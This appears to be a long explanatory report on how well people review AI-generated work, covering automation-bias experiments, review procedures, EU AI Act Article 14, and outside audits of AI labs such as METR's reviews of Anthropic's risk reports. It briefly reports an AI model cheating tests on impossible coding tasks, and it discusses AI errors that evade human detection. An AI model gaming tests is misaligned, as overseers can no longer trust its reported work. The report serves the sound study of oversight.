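Their argument depends on what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result means. Developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model they want to release. A reviewer can check that an honesty test produced a score of 98%, but she can't look up whether a model with that score is safe.

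Checking citations and numbers against their sources also doesn't show whether the evidence was combined correctly. Suppose an assessment rests on ten studies, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten studies will mislead only about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, they may all mislead together one time in five. Every citation and number in the assessment could be accurate in both cases. A company's risk assessment can have the same flaw on a smaller scale, for example if ten sections each rate a risk as low and all rely on the vendor's test report.

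Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-written research to contain errors that are harder to spot than those in human research. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes people notice become rarer and the ones they overlook remain. This part of the argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The failures it cites in existing models are ones that people could detect. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. The testers could count the cheating attempts because they knew the tasks had no honest solution.

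In many fields, later events expose such mistakes. If the hiring system discriminates, rejected applicants may complain, and the company can correct its assessment. Bowkis and colleagues worry that, with a very powerful model, the first clear sign of an error could be a catastrophe. Reviewers would have less evidence to check if they looked at only a few key studies, but if an agent chose those studies, they would depend on its judgment about what mattered.

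They suggest testing review methods on problems with known answers. Researchers could take a finished research project too recent to be in an AI model's training data, have people without expertise work through it with the model's help, and compare their conclusions with the real results. They could also plant errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. These tests would provide known answers for checking the review method, but not for checking the safety assessment itself.

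## Which changes to the review help people catch more errors?

Planting errors can also show whether a change to an ordinary review works. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors under the old rules and 75% under the new ones. The new rules are an improvement unless reviewers also object to many more correct claims or need twice as long. Most experiments of this kind have used diagnoses, quiz questions or pictures, so their results may not fully apply to governance documents.

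### Answering before seeing the tool's answer

A reviewer who has already read the tool's answer, such as "90 days", tends to look for that figure when she checks it. One remedy is to make her answer the question herself before she sees the tool's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing methods with 199 online participants. People looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

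| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing methods more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without AI did even better. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. Participants also found the system more complex with forcing. The experiment did not show that choosing first worked better than waiting or clicking.

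Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing methods worsened automation bias or left physicians tired of alerts.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used longer documents in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, such as an analysis of customer reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

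People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered "what if" questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the comparison doesn't show that either method beats an ordinary review. Participants found combining the methods most helpful, but the combination had no clear advantage, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to what works.

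A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is even harder to interpret. In it, people who examined assumptions had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions. But faulty plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the unadjusted result. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy backwards here. If so, the assumption questions worked better than the main comparison suggests.

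Showing people an AI agent's assumptions may save them time without improving their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Answering before seeing the tool's answer also takes a lot of time, because the reviewer has to redo part of the tool's work. At ten minutes per claim, 400 claims would take about 67 hours, while the hypothetical company would need only 40 hours to write the risk assessment by hand. The method is practical only for a few dozen important claims.

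### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A reviewer can accept the tool's answer, check it with the help of an explanation, or work out the answer herself. If checking takes as long as working it out, the explanation saves her no time, and accepting the answer is still the easiest choice. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) gives a slightly broader condition, that an explanation must make checking easier or more worthwhile.

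For the retention period, a useful explanation would link to the clause and list every later amendment, which might cut a fifteen-minute search to one minute. An explanation that the vendor's safeguards are adequate "because they follow industry practice" saves almost no time, since the reviewer would still have to compare the safeguards with the practice.

Tests with LLMs mostly fit this account. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, while sources helped them reject the wrong ones. In the CSIRO experiment, people were also better at judging wrong answers with source passages than with an LLM's explanation.

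A large medical experiment seems to contradict this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis, either alone or with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points, which could be due to chance.

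Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the LLM's step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find its errors, but their other results only weakly support this. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and 25% to 31% of those that came without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), so some of the gain probably came from better advice. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when they compared only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

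### Arguments for and against

A governance tool normally presents only the evidence for its own answer. The consultancy BCG recommends that tools also summarise the evidence against that answer, but gives no experimental results to support this.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of this idea in the first of two studies. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered first and then questioned an older OpenAI model, which answered three of the four correctly. Before that conversation, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers.

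People who read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The difference could be chance, and the model alone would have scored 75%. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That is the improvement a reviewer needs, but someone should repeat the analysis before a company relies on it. Reading the arguments also made people's stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

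A list of alternatives doesn't have the same effect as an argument against the tool's answer. In Spitzer's study, some radiologists received five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time, far more often than radiologists who saw a single diagnosis.

### Reviewers who do their own research

The participants in the first study had only the model to consult. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers time to research the answers. Each person worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects. They recorded their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right.

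Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They were right about 74% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without research. Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them.

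The experiment doesn't prove that seeing the AI's answer caused this. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and scored 73% on average, so the questions may have misled people anyway. Two of them did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Everyone in both studies recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, so there is no comparison group to show whether that helped.

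Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. The suggestions didn't help overall, and they slightly reduced accuracy in the first wave of participants. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert, so reviewers should be wary of a tool that tells them what to check.

At 20 minutes each, researching 400 claims would take 133 hours. What the reviewer looks for may matter more than how long she spends looking. If she searches the vendor's folder for "90 days", she will find the original contract and become more certain of a wrong claim. If she asks what would make the claim false, she has a reason to look for an amendment. Advising reviewers to ask that question is reasonable, but Recchia's experiments didn't test it.

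### Warnings and training

A general warning is easy to add but seems to achieve very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 medical students diagnose three cases and then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Of those who saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, 15.9% changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.3% of those who didn't see it.

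Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so there was little over-reliance for the warning to reduce. The researchers had also made the cases deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. But knowing that their automated aid could fail didn't protect Skitka's students either.

The effect of training is harder to judge. Flawed advice still misled some of the trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the training.

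A warning about a particular answer is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

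The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings also depend on the accuracy of the models that produce them. If all three models missed the same amendment, the 90-day claim would get a green light, and the reviewer might check it less carefully than if she had seen no light.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, proposes a different kind of training, in which people regularly practise working without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This could help because experienced reviewers usually catch more errors, but the article doesn't test it. For a compliance team, it might mean writing one risk assessment a year without AI, which would take about 40 hours.

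### Accountability for the result or the process

A company can judge a reviewer by her results (whether she caught the errors) or by her process (how she checked). Most of the evidence is about judging by results, and it is discouraging. Holding pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in Mosier's simulated flights, and the small bonus for Beck's participants also had no significant effect.

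Recchia and colleagues tried larger rewards. In their second study, a later wave of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in wrong answers. Their accuracy was about 75%, close to the earlier wave's, although the researchers had also changed other instructions. In the first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference. That bonus depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating their questions, so it rewarded accuracy only very indirectly.

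Observing reviewers may help somewhat. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets overall when a camera recorded them, but the camera did not reduce their tendency to miss rare ones.

None of these experiments compared accountability for the result with accountability for the process. Asking reviewers to record their process is reasonable because a colleague can check the record. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has people work out the answer independently, recalculate quantities from the original inputs, quote the evidence where results differ and record how long they took. For the retention period, the reviewer would record the clause, the date of the latest amendment and where she looked for later ones. At a minute per claim,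 this would add almost seven hours to a review of all 400 claims.

A company can judge reviewers by their results only if it knows some of the right answers, and the most direct way to know them is to plant errors for reviewers to find.

### Planted errors with feedback

For years, airports have used planted errors to test screeners. Security software adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that the images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. At many airports, screeners who find too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

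Becker and colleagues tested whether the method helps people find real targets. Students searched for letters that each appeared in only 10% of the displays. The researchers mixed in extra displays with a planted letter and gave feedback after them. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a detectable increase in false alarms. The students had to examine 50 extra displays for every 150 real ones, which increased their work by a third.

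The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted letter was a T, they became better at finding T but not O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, not because they examined more of the display. A company that plants only wrong dates may therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong dates but not other errors.

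The planted errors must also look real. Professional screeners judged that 34% of the planted images at one airport looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners there found 88% of the planted images, but some of those may have been easy to recognise as tests, so the figure may overstate how well they would find a real weapon.

It also takes work to write errors that are hard to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in psychology papers, based on a list of 62 error types. The first errors were so easy to spot that AI reviewers found nearly all of them. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as adding mistakes. In a risk assessment, someone might delete the words "except during appeals" from a sentence about when the vendor erases data.

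Even a good set of planted errors measures only how well people detect the types of error it contains, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. It doesn't measure false alarms, so the company must also count objections to correct claims.

BCG recommends occasionally planting errors, with an alert when the reviewer misses one. It also suggests comparing the tool's error rate with the reviewers' rejection rate, which is easier. If tests show that a tool is wrong 20% of the time but reviewers reject only 5% of its outputs, there is probably a problem. Even if the rates match, reviewers may be rejecting the wrong outputs.

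### Limits on workload

BCG also advises companies to include review time in the business case for an AI tool, because managers who have promised savings will otherwise press reviewers to hurry. BCG gives no measurements, and the experimental support is indirect. For example, programmers spent more time on tasks where they caught a hidden defect.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets when they had to wait before answering or saw the display in two halves. Limiting reviewers' workload makes a proper check possible but doesn't ensure that they do one.

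A company can calculate how many claims a reviewer has time to check. At the CSIRO speed of 45.8 seconds per judgement, plus two minutes to find the right document, each claim takes about 2 minutes 46 seconds. A reviewer with four free hours can therefore check about 87 claims. If her queue contains 200, the company needs more hours or reviewers, or it has to accept that she won't check most of them properly.

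### A review procedure for the 400 claims

Suppose the invented company stops using the tool's own triage and reviews its risk assessment as follows. "Tested" means researchers have tried the method on some task, though not necessarily on governance documents.

| Step | Items | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone who knows the business selects the claims that could do serious harm if false | 30 | Not counted | Reasonable |
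| 2. Code compares dates, numbers and quotations with the sources | 150 | Minutes, once set up | Tested |
| 3. The reviewer answers the question behind each harmful claim before seeing the tool's answer | 30 | 5 h | Tested, with mixed results |
| 4. The reviewer checks a random sample of the other claims, with source passages but no labels or AI explanations | 60 of 220 | 2 h 46 min | Passages tested; hiding labels reasonable |
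| 5. A colleague adds planted errors to the sample, and the reviewer gets feedback | 5 | 14 min | Tested in picture searches |
| 6. The reviewer draws complaints from the recruiter's inbox and looks for them in the document | 20 complaints | 1 h | Reasonable |
| 7. If the sample contains too many errors, the reviewer checks the rest of the group | 160 | 7 h 22 min | Reasonable |

The retention period belongs among the 30 harmful claims, even though code could match "90 days" to the original contract. The reviewer gets the question "How long does the vendor keep applicants' data?" and has to look for amendments before she answers. She records the clause she relied on before she sees the tool's claim.

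To plant the errors, the colleague takes five claims that somebody has already verified and changes each in a different way. One might get a wrong figure, another might quote an outdated clause, and a third might cite a real source that doesn't support it. The colleague keeps the originals, and before anyone signs, a program confirms that all five have been restored.

The planted errors measure the reviewer's catch rate, which the company needs to interpret the sample:

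estimated errors in the group = (errors found ÷ claims sampled) × claims in the group ÷ catch rate

Suppose the reviewer has caught 15 of the 20 errors planted in the last four assessments, or 75%, and now finds five real errors in a sample of 60 from 220 claims. Dividing by 0.75 to allow for the errors she misses, the estimate is 5/60 × 220 ÷ 0.75, or about 24 errors. If a tenth of the claims in each group are wrong, the true number is 22.

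However, catching 15 out of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. That uncertainty alone would put the estimate anywhere from 20 to 36 errors. If reviewers caught 75 out of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 65% and 83%. The company will also underestimate how many real errors remain if the planted ones are easier to spot.

The company should decide in advance how many errors it will tolerate. If it accepts up to five among the 220 claims, she can stop after finding one error in the sample, which suggests a total of 4.9. Finding two suggests almost ten, so she must check the other 160 claims. If the group contains 22 errors, there is only about a 4% chance that she finds fewer than two and stops too early. If a better tool leaves four errors in the group, she would still have to check the other 160 claims about one time in five.

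The first six steps take nine hours, and the seventh brings the total to a little over 16. If the code catches 83% of the errors in its group, as the checker for medical-device reports did with dates and numbers, and the reviewer catches 75% of those she sees, about nine of the 40 errors will remain. The tool's own triage left 22, but that review would have taken less than four hours at the same speed. Most of the improvement comes from checking more claims. If the company skipped the seventh step to meet a deadline, about 21 errors would remain, almost as many as with the tool's triage. However, the reviewer would have checked the most dangerous claims, and the company would know that the document was not ready to sign.

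## Can legal duties and outside auditors make review effective?

The invented company could adopt the seven-step procedure and then skip the last step as soon as a deadline got tight. A law could make effective review compulsory, and an outside auditor could check whether it happens. The EU's AI Act makes effective review compulsory for some AI systems, and six large US companies have promised to try outside auditing.

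### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names.

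Article 26 separately requires the company that uses the system, known as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention automation bias.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Requiring them to work separately fits the experiments in which independent checkers did better. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

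None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted that year, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

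*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The invented company's screening system is therefore high-risk, and Article 14 will protect the recruiter who looks at the applications it rejects. But the LLM tool that wrote the risk assessment doesn't screen anybody, so Article 14 won't help the reviewer with 400 claims to check. A governance tool would fall under Article 14 only if it did one of the jobs listed in Annex III itself. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, for example, so a compliance product that scored employees on their conduct would probably count.

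### Awareness and its limits

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the explicit duty to address that bias only on the provider, although the deployer can also reduce it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of reviewers, which also affect how much people over-rely on a system. If the invented company gives its recruiter four hours to check 500 rejected applications, she has about 29 seconds for each, whatever the vendor has told her about automation bias.

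Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. The experiments with general warnings suggest that notification alone would achieve little.

The law could also lead providers to overcorrect for automation bias. To show it has dealt with the problem, a provider might design a system that constantly displays warnings that its output may be wrong. Overseers might then reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by those decisions.

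Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a regulator should judge the duty by its effect, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a single bad decision proves very little, because a recruiter who confirms a wrong rejection may have trusted the system too much or misjudged the applicant herself. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare many decisions made with and without the system, which is slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine the instructions and the timestamps, and 50 approvals in one minute would be hard to defend.

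A court may not know which decisions were wrong. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring system uses the four-fifths threshold as its test of fairness. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the deployer might reasonably see no problem. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. An overseer who accepts the result has shown automation bias only if the result was wrong, and the provider, the deployer and a judge may disagree about whether it was.

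Some systems will escape the duty. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews this decision beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a system that only "supports" a decision can still determine it if the person usually follows the system's advice. They suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exception.

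European data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may be stricter than the AI Act on human oversight. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making what the court would consider an automated decision.

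### The Commission's hiring and lending experiment

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair.

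The people reviewing the recommendations did not filter out the unfair ones. The AI's design made more difference. The fair version reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate bias, because the professionals' own prejudices still influenced the outcome. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that professionals need clearer guidelines on when to override an AI.

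Automation bias may only partly explain why reviewers miss discrimination, which is often visible only across many decisions. A recruiter who sees that the system has rejected one woman can't tell whether it rejects women too often, and training her to be more alert won't give her that information. Someone with access to all the decisions would have to compare the rejection rates for women and men.

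### Safeguard, shield or testable claim

The case for requiring human review holds even if reviewers miss some errors. A rejected applicant needs somebody with the authority to change the decision, and somebody must be able to switch off a faulty system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a choice to accept occasional human mistakes to keep humans in charge of decisions. Reviewers also sometimes catch errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

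Ben Green considers such rules harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require. In his view, the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In the invented company, the reviewer could be blamed for 16 errors that the tool never sent her.

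*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's post on the Commission's Futurium forum, puts this more strongly. It calls the reviewer a human shield and treats Sullivan & Cromwell's filing as conclusive proof that no human review can catch confident AI errors. But opposing lawyers did find the errors in that filing. They had a strong reason to look, which is a reason to change the conditions of review rather than give up on it.

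Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the case. The Parliament Magazine article makes a similar proposal for the AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems would have to run randomised trials to test whether people can use good advice and reject bad advice. If oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody could use the system in that form. The article also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

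Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose a vendor wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters catch from 50% to 70%. By a standard calculation, each group must see about 90 wrong recommendations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, each group needs about 900 applications. In practice the vendor would need somewhat more, because one recruiter's decisions tend to resemble each other. Planting errors would reduce the number and also let the vendor know which recommendations were wrong, which real hiring decisions don't reveal.

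The result of a successful trial would apply only to the conditions tested. If the vendor changes the model or the deployer doubles the workload, the result may no longer hold, so somebody would have to repeat the test. Laux and Ruschemeier say testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist would be cheaper, but a company could complete it without learning how many errors its reviewers miss.

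### What an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor can run such tests or repeat part of the review only with the right information, which even the company responsible for the system may not have. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with an Italian bank, found that a company that builds a recruitment system on another developer's LLM may struggle to get the technical details it needs to show compliance with the Act. An auditor who sees only the company's finished documents has even less information.

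A recent case shows the difference access can make. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed this conclusion to investors.

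The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

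In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement could have passed an ordinary fact-check, because 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Nobody could have noticed this from the public report alone.

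METR had much less access in two other reviews that autumn. METR (2026) based its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided, and ran only a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". By contrast, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that for the research on acceleration, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

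| METR's review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Information from Anthropic and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

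Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. However, the internal scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Staff surveys are no substitute for such data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated the speed-up in the company's model progress at about two times. These figures measure different things, but an auditor who had only the poll might easily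 have mistaken the first for the second.

METR's estimate is uncertain. It said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. With access to source data, METR found a gap between the public and private reports, but it did not establish how fast Anthropic was moving.

### The White House commitments

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed on dates for outside audits and other safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

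| Due by | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls and, as a goal only, have independent board members review whether it is keeping its promises |

The dates put into practice an accord the companies signed in September. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

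*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This wording doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see or what the public will learn. A company could meet the deadline by hiring METR with the access it had in November, or by hiring a firm that reads only finished reports. The two auditors might publish similar findings, although only METR, with that access, could have found the gap in Anthropic's August report.

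### Money, access and redactions

If a company pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. The Futurium post compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. The allegations against Delve also show why calling an auditor independent isn't enough.

METR avoids part of this problem because it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But an unpaid auditor can still depend on the company for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies,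 and thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of those employees.

In September, Gyges claimed that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. Two months later, METR publicly questioned part of Anthropic's risk report, which counts against that claim. This doesn't answer his point about authority, because METR could publish a finding but could not make the company act on it.

A company can limit an audit by withholding evidence from the auditor or by keeping it out of the published report. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for data, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Suppose an auditor of the invented company can see the sources for only 300 of the 400 claims. He checks 45 of these at random and finds no errors. By the rule of three, there are probably no more than about 20 errors among the 300, but his sample provides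 no information about the other 100. If the company chose which sources to withhold, those 100 claims might be the worst in the document.

Redactions prevent readers from checking an auditor's conclusions, even though the auditor has seen the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement, much as the invented company's board relies on a signature.

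METR's readers are still better off than that board because they know roughly what is missing. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator or a second auditor with access to the full version could check the missing material, and Mowshowitz suggests the US Congress should ask to see it.

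### Auditors who use the same tools

An outside auditor may also miss the same errors as the company. The Futurium post warns that oversight products often run on the same models as the systems they monitor. It offers no data, but the experiments on correlated errors support the concern. If the invented company's auditor pastes the risk assessment and the original contract into the same LLM, he will probably confirm the 90-day retention period.

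METR's work for the November assessment involved some of this overlap. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI models, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. So METR relied partly on Anthropic's models to analyse data about Anthropic. There is no sign that this distorted the results, and much of the analysis may have been calculations that anyone with the data could repeat without AI. An auditor can reduce the risk by recalculating the main figures in ordinary code and giving the questions that need judgement to people who haven't seen the model's answer.
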